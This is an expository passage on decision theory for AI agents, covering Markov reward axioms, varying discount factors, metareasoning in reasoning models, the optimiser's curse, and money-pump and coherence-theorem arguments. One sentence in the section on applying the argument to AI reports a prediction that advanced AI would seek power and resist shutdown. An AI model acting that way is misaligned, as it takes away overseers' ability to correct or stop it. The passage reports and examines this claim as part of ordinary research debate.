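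If the agent's preferences over lotteries of histories satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, rewards trivially exist, because the reward for each step can be defined as the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. However, the agent may need to remember the whole history to compute this reward. A *Markov reward* depends only on the latest step, and it requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call *Temporal γ-Indifference*.

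Let *x* be a step, meaning an observation and an action, and let *A* and *B* be two ways things might continue. The axiom requires each step to have a number γ(*x*) between 0 and 1 such that, for all *A* and *B*, the agent is indifferent between these lotteries:

- "*x*, then *A*" with probability 1/(1 + γ(*x*)), otherwise *B*
- "*x*, then *B*" with probability 1/(1 + γ(*x*)), otherwise *A*

In terms of utilities, this means that

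u(*x*, then *A*) − u(*x*, then *B*) = γ(*x*) × [u(*A*) − u(*B*)].

So putting the same step before two continuations multiplies the difference in their values by a factor that depends only on the step. Suppose one continuation is worth 100 and the other 40. If a day that earns 4 comes first and γ is 0.9, the full sequences are worth 94 and 40, and the gap shrinks from 60 to 54.

The reward formula comes from taking *B* to be the empty history, in which nothing further happens, and setting its utility to 0. The equation becomes u(*x*, then *A*) = u(*x*) + γ(*x*) × u(*A*), so u(*x*) is the reward for the step. Conversely, any utility with this form satisfies the axiom. Bowling and colleagues therefore conclude that preferences over histories fit some Markov reward exactly when they satisfy all five axioms.

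Given the other four axioms, the fifth axiom without its upper limit of 1 on γ(*x*) is equivalent to *memorylessness*, the condition that past events never change how the agent ranks what might come next. The hyperbolic agent violates this condition because it prefers 50 now to 60 tomorrow, but prefers the 60 when ten empty days precede both options.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Memorylessness also fails in some reasonable tasks. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by David Abel and colleagues, gives a simple example with two states and two actions, in which the acceptable policies are the ones that choose a different action in each state. Suppose a server alternates between a day shift and a night shift, and after each shift the agent stores a backup in Dublin or Oslo. The operator doesn't care which site the agent uses for which shift, as long as it uses both.

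A reward that depends only on the current shift and site can't express a preference for using different sites by day and at night. Under that preference, Oslo must score higher than Dublin at night if the agent used Dublin by day, and lower if it used Oslo. But this kind of reward gives each site the same night score whichever site the agent used by day.

The task becomes easy if the state includes the site of the last backup, because the agent can then get a reward of 1 whenever it switches. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves that this remedy works more generally. A monitor, a small program that tracks the relevant part of the history, supplies the reward. Adding the monitor's state to the agent's makes the reward Markov, and an optimal policy for the enlarged problem is also optimal for the original one. The enlarged problem has more states, though,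 so it takes longer to solve. Abel and colleagues also found efficient algorithms that check whether a Markov reward can express a given task and construct the reward if it can.

Such examples refute the reward hypothesis only if the designer has to use the states as given, since a designer who may add memory to the state can express the backup task. Preferences can also depend on the past without being dynamically inconsistent. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms under which an agent always agrees with its future self and can compute its utility step by step, even though how it combines the present with the future depends on its history.

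Another of Abel's examples concerns an action the agent never takes. An operator might want an agent that *would* keep the backups in an emergency, even if no emergency can occur under the agent's policy. Two policies that differ only in what they would do in an emergency produce identical histories, and Bowling and colleagues assume that such policies are equally good. No reward can favour one over the other, even with added memory.

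### Discount factors that vary

Bowling and colleagues let the discount factor differ from step to step, whereas most MDPs use a single γ. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a similar formula from a different set of axioms. His axioms apply to *prospects*, which are pairs of a starting state and a policy. Besides the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, he assumes dynamic consistency, indifference between policies that produce identical behaviour, and a condition that makes the far future matter less and less.

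Dynamic consistency requires the agent to rank its possible later plans the same way before and after it takes action *a*. As discussed earlier, two von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions that give the same ranking can differ only in zero point and unit. The value of *a* followed by a plan must therefore equal a constant plus a positive multiple of that plan's value after *a*. The constant is the reward for *a*, and the multiple is its discount factor. Under this argument, the discount factor can vary between actions and can even be 1 or more, as long as the factors multiplied together still discount the future in the long run.

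Pitis gives an example that no single discount factor fits. A traveller walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths, with utilities of 100, 0 and 50, and can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up. When Pitis used a discount factor of 0.9 and chose rewards to match five of the traveller's options, two of the remaining values came out as −30 and −20, which put them in the wrong order. The same reversal occurs for every fixed discount factor below 1.

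Pitis proved that, for any preferences that satisfy his axioms and any γ below 1, some reward function gives the correct optimal policy and its correct value. Errors appear only in the ranking of worse policies, so they matter less for an agent that finds the best policy. But an agent in a complicated environment may never find it, and then its choices depend on that ranking.

### Limits, priorities and running totals

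Some common engineering goals violate one of the original four axioms. Suppose the operator wants the highest earnings, subject to an average of at most one outage a month. Plan A earns 10 with one outage, and plan B earns 20 with two, so A is better because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin flip decides between each plan and a third plan that earns nothing and has no outages. The mixture with B earns 10 on average with an average of one outage, which is allowed, so it beats the mixture with A, which earns only 5 on average. This reversal violates Independence. Bowling and colleagues show that such constrained goals can also violate Continuity.

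Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, studied agents whose preferences violate only Continuity, such as one that treats a leak of the customer database as infinitely bad. Memoryless agents of this kind still have rewards, but each reward is a list of numbers in order of priority. With one infinitely bad outcome, two numbers are enough: the chance of avoiding that outcome, then the expected reward. In one example, the agent gives up a large reward to take a safer route, but chooses the larger reward when both routes are equally risky. They found that optimal policies for such agents keep many useful properties of ordinary MDPs that are lost when goals are constrained.

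Other goals depend on a running total. If an agent has to keep a month's spending between 900 and 1,000, the value of spending another 50 depends on how much it has already spent, so the state has to include the total so far. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) examines utilities of the total when the discount factor is fixed. The fixed-discount version of Bowling's axiom holds only if multiplying every total by γ also multiplies its utility, relative to the utility of a zero total, by a constant. A square-root utility meets this condition, but a target such as "at least 1,000" does not when γ is below 1. Moghimi and colleagues removed this restriction for tasks with a known end date by letting the policy depend on the date as well as the running total.

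Besides the five axioms, Bowling's theorem needs an assumption about how to compare policies that run forever. One policy counts as at least as good as another if, from some point on, its history so far is always at least as good as the other's. If the policy with the better history keeps changing forever, the agent neither prefers one policy nor is indifferent between them. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe this assumption as one natural choice among several and regard the study of alternatives as largely open. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that open-ended evolution is a kind of goal-directed behaviour that the reward hypothesis was not designed to capture.

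### Rewarding the ability to choose

Many reinforcement-learning systems choose actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ), so they don't always take the action with the highest Q. A larger β makes the best action more likely. In a common version, the value of a state also includes a bonus for spreading choices across several actions. If two actions are each worth 90 and β is 0.1, the state is worth about 96.9. The bonus violates Independence, which requires a coin toss between two outcomes worth 90 to be worth exactly 90.

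*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) resolves the conflict by applying Independence only to chance events in the environment. The agent's own choices follow other rules, mainly independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding an option doesn't change how the agent compares any two existing options. Pitis derives both the choice probabilities and the bonus from these assumptions. The bonus measures how much the agent values choosing for itself over having the same outcomes imposed on it. Designers have to decide whether they want an agent with that preference.

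Pitis acknowledges that one assumption, which ties an action's probability to the value lost by removing it, is strong and that much of the result depends on it. Independence of irrelevant alternatives also gives poor results when options are near-duplicates. If waiting and repairing have equal value, the agent repairs half the time. If a second, equally good repair tool becomes available and counts as a separate action, the agent repairs two-thirds of the time, although nothing about the server has changed.

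## How the agent chooses when exact calculation is impossible

The server's agent could compare installing with postponing in two lines of arithmetic because somebody had already reduced its problem to two actions and two states, but few real problems are that small.

If the server has 100 components, each either healthy or degraded, it has about 10³⁰ possible states. Value iteration updates every state in every round, so a computer that handled a billion states a second would need about 40 trillion years for one round. Hidden states make planning harder, because the best action then depends on everything the agent has observed. If a diagnostic gives one of two results each day, there are over a billion possible sequences of results in a month, and a full plan covers all of them.

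Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning a fixed number of steps ahead with hidden states is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no exact algorithm for such problems stays fast as they grow. Planning with no end date is harder still. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that no algorithm can always tell whether there is such a plan whose chance of success exceeds a given threshold. Both results concern the worst case, and many problems are easier.

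A faster computer also can't help with outcomes that nobody thought to list.

### When more thinking is worth its cost

An agent that can't finish the calculation has to decide when to stop. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed in 1991 that it treat each piece of thinking as an action with a benefit and a cost. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of a computation *c* in a form equivalent to this:

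VOC(*c*) = E[maxₐ EU(*a*) after *c*] − maxₐ EU(*a*) now − cost(*c*)

The agent carries out the computation with the highest value, and it acts once no computation has a positive value.

Suppose the agent estimates the expected utility of installing an update at 80 and of postponing it at 70. It could first spend an hour tracing how the new code would interact with its database, which it expects to move the estimate for installing to 95 or 65 with equal probability. If the estimate rises, the agent installs the update, as it would have without the analysis. If it falls, the agent postpones and gets 70 instead of 65. The analysis is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the agent should do it only if an hour's delay reduces utility by less than that.

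The arithmetic for valuing a computation is the same as for valuing a test. Unlike a test, which supplies new evidence, a computation works out what follows from evidence the agent already has. An agent that fully obeyed the rules of probability would already know what follows, so it would never need to compute anything.

An agent that looks only one computation ahead can stop too soon. Suppose going ahead has an estimated utility of 80 and postponing has a utility of 70. One step of analysis would move the estimate to 88 or 72 with equal probability, and a second step would move it up or down by another 8. Going ahead remains better after the first step either way, so an agent that values one step at a time sees no benefit in that step and never starts. But if the first step lowers the estimate to 72, the second has an even chance of lowering it to 64, which would make postponing better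 by 6. An agent that takes the second step only when the first lowers the estimate gains 1.5 on average from better decisions. If each step reduces utility by 0.5, the agent loses 0.75 on average to the analysis, for a net gain of 0.75.

### Stopping the regress

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation, so the agent would have to decide whether that was worth doing, then whether *that* decision was worth making, and so on. Russell and Subramanian add in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original decision. Engineers usually stop after one level, using a rule that they worked out in advance and that takes little computation, such as one for how many moves a chess program should look ahead. The economist Herbert Simon studied another such rule, *satisficing*, in which the agent searches until it finds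 an option that meets a preset standard.

Russell and Subramanian's own solution was to evaluate programs instead of actions or deliberations. A program is *bounded optimal* for a machine M and a set of environments **E** if it is

argmax V(*l*, M, **E**), over all programs *l* that M can run,

where V is the expected utility of running the program in those environments, including the effects of any delay. The regress stops because the program just runs. It doesn't have to justify how long it thinks, since V already reflects that time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected results at tournament chess, although nobody knows which.

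The best program for an agent depends on both its hardware and its environment, as in the example of a machine that sorts mail by reading addresses. Suppose the machine must finish with each letter before the next one arrives, and it has two recognition methods. One takes 5 seconds and makes decisions worth 0.5 on average, and the other takes 7 seconds and makes decisions worth 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 8 seconds, the slower method is better. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within 10 seconds, the slower method has only a 30% chance of finishing and is worth 0.21 on average, while the faster one is worth 0.25. On a machine twice as fast, the slower method is better again, at 0.455 to 0.375.

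A designer who doesn't know how much time the program will have can make it run a one-second method, then a two-second method, then a four-second method and so on, keeping the best answer so far. Russell and Subramanian showed that if each method is the best for its time limit, this program, run on a machine four times as fast, always has an answer at least as good as that of a program built for the actual deadline and run on the slower machine.

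Bounded optimality leaves the designer with the hard problem of finding the best program for the agent to run. Russell and Subramanian found optimal programs only for very simple agents, and they expected the strict standard to be difficult to meet when there are more programs to choose from. Training a neural network is also a search over programs, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

### How reasoning models spend their computation

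A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It writes these steps in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, so researchers can measure how much it thinks by counting tokens.

De Sabbata and colleagues trained three small models with a version of Russell and Wefald's rule. For each question, they sampled four chains of reasoning and trained the model on the one with the best score. A chain's score was the amount it raised the model's log-probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for length. The trained models generated 20–37% fewer tokens than two comparison methods and were about as accurate. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a model to use the first token of its response to choose between no, brief and long reasoning, so deciding how long to think takes almost no extra computation.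 In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) stop a model when it is confident or when the problem looks unsolvable.

Researchers can also measure how much a little more reasoning helps. In *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026) paused two models partway through maths problems and compared answering at once with reasoning for another 256 tokens. The extra reasoning corrected 26.6% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers and made 1.4% of its right answers wrong. For a DeepSeek model of similar size, the figures were 18.9% and 1.9%. At these average rates, and ignoring the extra time and compute, Qwen3 should keep reasoning whenever its current answer has more than a 5% chance of being wrong, and the DeepSeek model whenever the chance is above 9%.

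More reasoning about a wrong answer is worthwhile only if the model can correct it. Chu and colleagues tested simple rules for when to stop reasoning, which mostly detected which answers were currently wrong and were little help in predicting which wrong answers more reasoning would fix.

Models do worse when several questions share one limit on reasoning. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven Qwen and DeepSeek models exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths questions, with a point value for each question and a limit on total reasoning. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. The correlation between a question's points and the tokens a model used on it was between 0.00 and 0.11, where 1 means that questions worth more always got more tokens.

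To check whether the models picked good questions, the researchers had each model solve every question alone with a large token budget, then ranked the questions by points per token. In the 10-question exams, the questions the models worked on overlapped with the best-ranked ones by 59%, the same as if they had chosen at random. On average, a model used 32% of its tokens on questions it had failed even with the large budget. On the 20-question exams, the models scored 5 points lower than they did when the researchers split the budget equally among the questions, but on the 5-question exams they scored 2.6 points higher. Telling models to plan their time made them attempt more questions but didn't direct their effort to the valuable ones. The study included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose models may behave differently.

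### The optimiser's curse

An agent that stops calculating early has only rough estimates of its options. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, because an option can rank first by being good or by being overestimated. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

The proof takes one line. Let each option *i* have a true value μᵢ and an estimate Vᵢ whose average is μᵢ. Let *b* be the option that is truly best and *c* the one the agent chooses. The agent chose *c* for its high estimate, so V_c is never below V_b. Therefore

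E[V_c] ≥ E[V_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_c].

On average, the chosen option's estimated value is at least as high as the best option's true value, which is at least as high as the chosen option's true value. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates this upward bias to overfitting in machine learning, where the model that best fits the training data looks better than it is.

Suppose every option is truly worth 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that all *n* estimates are below *x* is Φ(*x*)ⁿ, where Φ(*x*) is the chance for a single estimate. This chance falls as *n* grows, so the highest estimate tends to rise. It averages about 1.54 with 10 options, 2.51 with 100, and nearly 5 with a million. A program that picks the plan with the highest estimate will therefore overestimate its choice by more, on average, if it searches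 more plans with equally rough estimates.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when one option is clearly better than the others. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original figures covers three options with equally spaced true values. The agent overestimates the value of its choice by an average of 0.85 standard deviations when the true values are all equal, 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart.

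The remedy is to move each estimate towards what the agent would have expected beforehand. If options of this kind have true values that average *m* with variance τ², and the estimate *v* has an error variance of σ², the corrected estimate is

*m* + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (*v* − *m*).

Suppose the server's agent is choosing between two database packages, and similar packages have had an average utility of 60 with a standard deviation of 10. The agent has tested the first package thoroughly but only looked briefly at the second.

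| | Thoroughly tested | Barely tested |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 78 | 90 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 5 | 20 |
| Weight on the estimate | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Corrected estimate | 74.4 | 66 |

The correction reverses the choice. If both estimates had been equally rough, the correction would have lowered them without changing their order. The agent would then choose the same package as it would without the correction but expect less from it, which could still matter if it could also keep the current database.

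The correction works well only if the prior is accurate. When every option is truly worth 0 but the agent assumes that true values vary with a standard deviation of 1, the correction only halves the estimates, and the best of 100 options still appears to be worth about 1.25. If the assumed spread is too narrow, the agent undervalues an option that really is exceptional. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reduces this second problem by shrinking extreme estimates less. With a prior average of 0 and variances of 1 for both the prior and the estimation error, the ordinary formula turns an estimate of 10 into 5, and the paper's formula turns it into about 9.6. However, the paper's formula also barely reduces an estimate that is extreme because of a mistake.

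Mudd and colleagues also show when the agent must adjust further for how it selected its options. A correct prior is enough if the agent tests many different changes and adopts those that do well, but if it tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the successful trials, it must also correct for the trials it left out.

Shrinking estimates helps much less with systematic errors in the agent's world model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a model that is accurate on most of its data but wrong where data are sparse. The search for the best treatment picks one from that sparse region. This treatment appears about as good as the true best one, but its actual benefit is zero.

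### Letting a language model fill in the table

Some systems get the entries in the decision table from a language model and do the arithmetic in ordinary code. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested an early example, DeLLMa, on choosing crops and stocks. The language model first lists uncertain factors, such as the weather, with a few possible values for each. It then rates each value from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and the code converts these ratings into probabilities. The code samples combinations of values, pairs them with actions, and has the model rank the pairs in small batches. The code then fits utilities to the rankings, averages them for each action, and picks the action with the highest average.

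Sampling is necessary because even ten factors with five values each give almost ten million states. The method treats the factors as independent, which is unrealistic for factors such as rainfall and crop prices.

In the farming test, the system read a government report on the fruit market from September 2021 and had to pick the fruit that would earn the most in the following year. DeLLMa, running on GPT-4, chose correctly in 73.3% of 120 problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model that answered directly, was correct in 33.3% at a similar cost. On stocks, DeLLMa scored 64.2% and o1-preview scored 35.0%.

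These percentages overstate how much evidence there is. The 120 farming problems are all the possible menus of two or more fruits from the same seven, in the same year. The most profitable fruit is on 63 of them, so a model that knew only which fruit that was could score at least 52.5%. Random guessing would score about 30%, so o1-preview did little better than chance. Newer reasoning models might do much better without the extra structure.

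Accurate probabilities also contributed little to DeLLMa's performance. In a smaller version of the farming test, GPT-4 scored 60.0% with its own probabilities and 58.3% when the researchers made every value of a factor equally likely. The difference was larger with Claude 3, which scored 40.8% and 32.5%. Much of the benefit seems to come from making the model compare actions under specific conditions. Liu and colleagues observed that when models answered directly, their answers tended to follow the report's overall tone and didn't account for other possible outcomes.

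The utilities are another weak point. DeLLMa infers them from rankings, which, like comparisons between chatbot responses, don't show how much better one result is than another. GPT-4's preferences matched those of human judges 70.4% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 77.5% of the time, but the judges were the researchers themselves. Still, a user can trace a recommendation to the entry responsible for it, as with a table that an engineer typed in.

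### Small worlds

Taken literally, Savage's theory requires a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of her life and choose one now, which he considered absurd. He thought even planning a picnic this way was beyond human ability. He therefore meant people to use the theory in *small worlds*, simplified problems whose states and outcomes they can list.

Leaving an outcome off the list can reverse a decision. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the update destroys the server's backups, an outcome with a utility of −500 that isn't in the agent's table. If the original estimate of 80 is right the other 95% of the time, installing is worth 0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × 500 = 51, well below the 70 for postponing, and the agent would not have discovered this by estimating the original 20% more carefully.

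The computer scientist Benjamin Recht makes a related criticism in *The Rationality of the Language Machines*. He argues that mathematical rationality requires unambiguous language and leaves out whatever nobody can measure, while natural language is always ambiguous and changing. Most people who consult a chatbot about a decision get advice in prose, not the result of an optimisation. A comment on his essay connects this to Savage: calling a choice rational presupposes a particular small world, and people often disagree about which one to use. A system like DeLLMa selects its small world when the language model lists the factors, before any calculation begins.

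One response is to add a row for "something else" to the table. The agent can estimate the row's probability from how often past updates had effects that nobody predicted. The row's utility is harder to estimate because it covers outcomes that nobody has described.

Every method of deciding leaves things out, including intuition and rules of thumb, so the methods should be compared by how well they do in the large world. Bounded optimality makes this comparison fair because it evaluates a program by its results rather than by whether its decision table was complete. A trial can show whether an agent that uses a crude table outperforms one that follows its instincts.

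This answers the claim that expected utility is useless outside small worlds, but it doesn't show that the method works well in any particular large world. The designer still needs either a list of environments with probabilities, which is itself a small world, or trials in the real environment. Trials usually miss rare disasters. For example, a fault that destroys the backups on one night in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a 1,000-night trial.

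## Whether cyclic or incomplete preferences can be exploited

The best-known reason to obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms is that an agent that violates them may accept a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves it with less than it could have kept for free. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that inconsistent preferences are irrational, and some AI researchers have used them to predict that very capable systems will maximise expected utility. The prediction needs more support than the philosophers' conclusion, because a flaw that is exploitable in principle may never cause a system any loss in practice.

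### A fee for every swap

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a job candidate in 1955 who could become a full professor on $5,000 (contract A), an associate professor on $5,500 (B) or an assistant professor on $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank matters more to him than an extra $500. But he prefers C to A, because an extra $1,000 matters more to him than rank.

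The candidate starts with contract A. For a $20 bribe, the dean swaps it for C. For another $20 the dean swaps C for B, and for a third $20 he swaps B for A. The candidate has paid $60 and holds contract A again. He still prefers C to A, so the dean can repeat the swaps.

An AI system could have the same kind of preferences, as the coding assistant did when it compared each pair of software libraries on a different feature. If each switch between libraries takes an hour of computing time, the assistant can waste three hours going around the cycle even if no one is trying to exploit it.

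The dean's scheme works only if the candidate treats each offer as though it were the last. If he knows that all three offers are coming and that the dean will stop at the first refusal, he can reason backwards. He would accept the third offer if he reached it, and end up with A. At the second offer, he is therefore choosing between keeping C and ending up with A after paying more bribes, so he would keep C. The first offer therefore gets him C for $20, which he prefers to A, so he accepts it and refuses the second.

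Gustafsson accepts that an agent that foresees the offers can avoid this version of the money pump. A rational person may still lose money to somebody with more information, so a money-pump argument is convincing only if the pump works on an agent that knows every offer in advance.

### Catching an agent that looks ahead

In Gustafsson's solution, the dean asks for the money first, offering to leave if the candidate pays $20 to keep contract A. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B at no charge. If the candidate refuses again, the dean offers to swap A for C. The table starts with the last offer because the candidate reasons backwards.

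| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: swap A for C | C | A | Accepts |
| Second: swap A for B | B | C, through the third offer | Accepts |
| First: pay $20 and keep A | A, minus $20 | B, through the second offer | Accepts |

The candidate pays $20 for a contract that he could have kept for free by refusing three times. If his preferences stay the same when every option improves by a penny, he can lose more than $1,000,000 in a longer version of the pump.

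Backward reasoning often requires an agent to predict that it would choose rationally even after making an irrational choice, and it is unclear why the agent should trust that prediction. Here the candidate stops at the first offer, so it is enough to assume that he stays rational as long as he has made no irrational choice. Suppose he could reach the third offer without having made an irrational choice. He would then take C, and he would have known this at the second offer. Refusing B would therefore have been irrational, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning, applied one step earlier, shows that refusing the first offer is irrational.

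The argument needs three further assumptions. The first is that an agent that prefers one thing to another is willing to pay at least a tiny amount to get the one it prefers. The second is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could keep for free. The third, which Gustafsson calls *decision-tree separability*, is that an agent's choice depends only on what it can still get, not on options it has already passed up.

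A resolute agent, which sticks to its plans, rejects separability. It would plan to refuse all three offers and then refuse them. Gustafsson makes the usual objection that this means acting against one's own preference. If making the plan changed the candidate's preferences instead, he escaped exploitation by giving up his cyclic preferences, which is consistent with the argument's conclusion. If making the plan removed his ability to accept, he had an extra option, to bind himself, which was not in the original problem and might require him to give something up. This last reply is weaker as a prediction about software, because a designer can build the commitment into a program before anyone tries to exploit it.

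The candidate might also say that he dislikes "A minus $20, when I could have had A" more than B. Gustafsson limits such redescriptions by counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. He thinks caring about a lost opportunity is like caring about a sunk cost. On this view Maurice, who thought it cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, may care about cowardice but not about which alternative was available. The argument therefore relies on a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, as well as on whether they are consistent.

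### Intransitive preferences without a cycle

Preferences can violate Transitivity without being cyclic. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. A commenter responding to Elliott Thornley, a critic of Gustafsson, describes a money pump for this case. The agent starts with C, pays $1 to swap it for B, and pays another $1 to swap B for A. Because it considers A and C equally good, it then accepts $1 to swap A for C, which leaves it with C again and $1 poorer.

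This simple money pump works only on a short-sighted agent. Gustafsson gives arguments that apply to agents with foresight, but they assume Completeness. The pump can also fail if the agent has no preference between A and C without being indifferent between them, because a dollar might then not persuade it to give up A.

Gustafsson's arguments for Independence (covered in the next section) and Continuity also rely on Completeness. His argument for Continuity uses only what he describes as almost a money pump. An agent that treats a leak of the customer database as infinitely bad would pay a fixed fee to remove even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a leak. This is only almost a money pump because the seller has to give up something, however little, in exchange for the fee.

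### The argument applied to AI

The argument about advanced AI has two premises. The first is that any agent whose choices don't fit expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, a plan that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies. If both are true, the choices of such an AI will fit expected utility. Writers who accept this conclusion often go on to predict that the AI would seek power and resist shutdown. A later section examines that prediction.

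The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in 2007. He claimed to derive expected utility from the absence of "vulnerabilities", which make a system "lose resources without benefit". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the proposal for functional decision theory, later wrote that a large family of "coherence theorems" supports a similar conclusion, that an observer can describe an agent's choices with probabilities and utilities if the agent doesn't needlessly undermine its own goals.

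Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), argues that none of the theorems people cite for the first premise establishes it.

| Theorem | What it shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's, Savage's, and Jeffrey's | Preferences that obey certain axioms fit expected utility | Any mention of losses |
| Dutch book theorems | Beliefs that break the rules of probability allow a sure loss | Any restriction on preferences |
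| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that obey certain axioms behave like probabilities | Any mention of losses or preferences |
| Complete class theorem | Undominated policies maximise expected utility for some prior | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

Thornley adds that Omohundro's derivation leaves out Completeness and so treats the absence of cycles as though it were Transitivity. Money-pump arguments do connect preferences with losses, but they depend on assumptions, such as separability, that an advanced AI might not satisfy.

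Some critics objected mainly to Thornley's title. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the title plainly wrong because all these results are theorems and all concern coherence in some sense. He compared it to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions might not hold. Thornley replied that people may use the term "coherence theorem" however they like, but the argument's first premise still has no proof. He is right about the argument, although a less sweeping title would have avoided much of the dispute.

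Habryka also doubted that the people Thornley quotes hold such a strong view. He argued that few people would deny that a powerful AI might violate the axioms only in some trivial matter that never comes up. Thornley replied that he was attacking the weaker claim that every agent whose choices don't fit expected utility would follow a dominated strategy in at least one *possible* situation. An agent that wouldn't do so in any possible situation would be a counterexample, and Thornley thinks that an agent with incomplete preferences can be one.

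### Telling a gap from indifference

An agent with incomplete preferences has at least one preferential gap, like the one described earlier between losing an hour of customer orders and losing the addresses of twenty customers. The gap differs from indifference because reducing the first loss to 59 minutes still doesn't make the agent prefer it.

Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg might not help someone decide, whereas adding a dollar to one of two equal piles of money would easily settle the choice between them.

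Having to choose something doesn't guarantee that an agent satisfies Completeness, because an agent with a gap in its preferences can also choose, for instance at random. Suppose the server's agent picks each loss half the time, still does so after 60 minutes is improved to 59, and always picks 59 minutes over 60 when offered those two. If choosing at random meant that two options had equal utility, both 59 and 60 minutes would have the same utility as losing the addresses, and the agent would have no reason to prefer 59 minutes to 60. An observer should still try improvements of several sizes, since an agent might not notice a very small one.

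We can represent an agent with incomplete preferences using several utility functions. The agent prefers one option to another only if every function ranks the first option higher.

| | Lose 59 minutes (A) | Lose 60 minutes (A−) | Lose 20 addresses (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First utility function | −59 | −60 | −40 |
| Second utility function | −59 | −60 | −240 |

Both functions rank A above A−, but they rank B differently relative to both, so the agent has a gap between B and each of the others. The first function values an address at 2 minutes of orders, and the second values it at 12. Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, dropped Completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's axioms and derived a representation of this general kind, with a set of expected utilities instead of a single one.

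### The pump for Completeness

Suppose the server is about to fail, and its agent has a recovery plan that will lose 59 minutes of orders (A). The agent knows that a vendor will make it two offers.

At the first offer, the agent can keep A or swap it for a plan that loses 20 addresses (B). It doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept. Only if it does, it gets a second offer, to keep B or swap it for a plan that loses 60 minutes of orders (A−). It doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may accept again. If it accepts both offers, it loses 60 minutes of orders when it could have lost 59, even though it knew about both offers from the start.

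However, the agent can avoid this result by refusing either offer, without going against any preference. The pump is also risky for the vendor, who may end up only exchanging B for A.

Thornley therefore proposes that agents with preference gaps never choose an option that is strictly worse than one they previously turned down. The server's agent may still swap A for B, but it must then refuse A−, because A− is worse than the A it gave up. Refusing doesn't make the agent worse off by its own standards, since it doesn't prefer A− to B.

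Thornley also argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between P and Q. A conflict would arise if the policy ruled out P for being worse than A, but the agent preferred P to Q. By transitivity, Q would also be worse than A. Everything the agent could get by turning down A would then be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned A down. The conflict therefore can't arise, and the same reasoning works with more than two options.

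The policy needs an exception for random events. Suppose the agent turns down the option of postponing the update, which has a utility of 70, and installs it instead. The update is faulty and the server goes down, for a utility of 0. A technician then offers to restore the old version with some data missing, which has a utility of 60. The original policy would forbid this repair because the agent turned down 70 earlier. After a commenter raised a similar case, Thornley limited the policy to choices where no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned down the earlier option.

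An agent can also have mistaken beliefs about its later options. It might give up A because it expects a later choice between an option slightly better than A and one slightly worse, then find that both are worse. Thornley attributes this loss to the agent's beliefs rather than its preferences, and an agent with complete preferences could make the same mistake.

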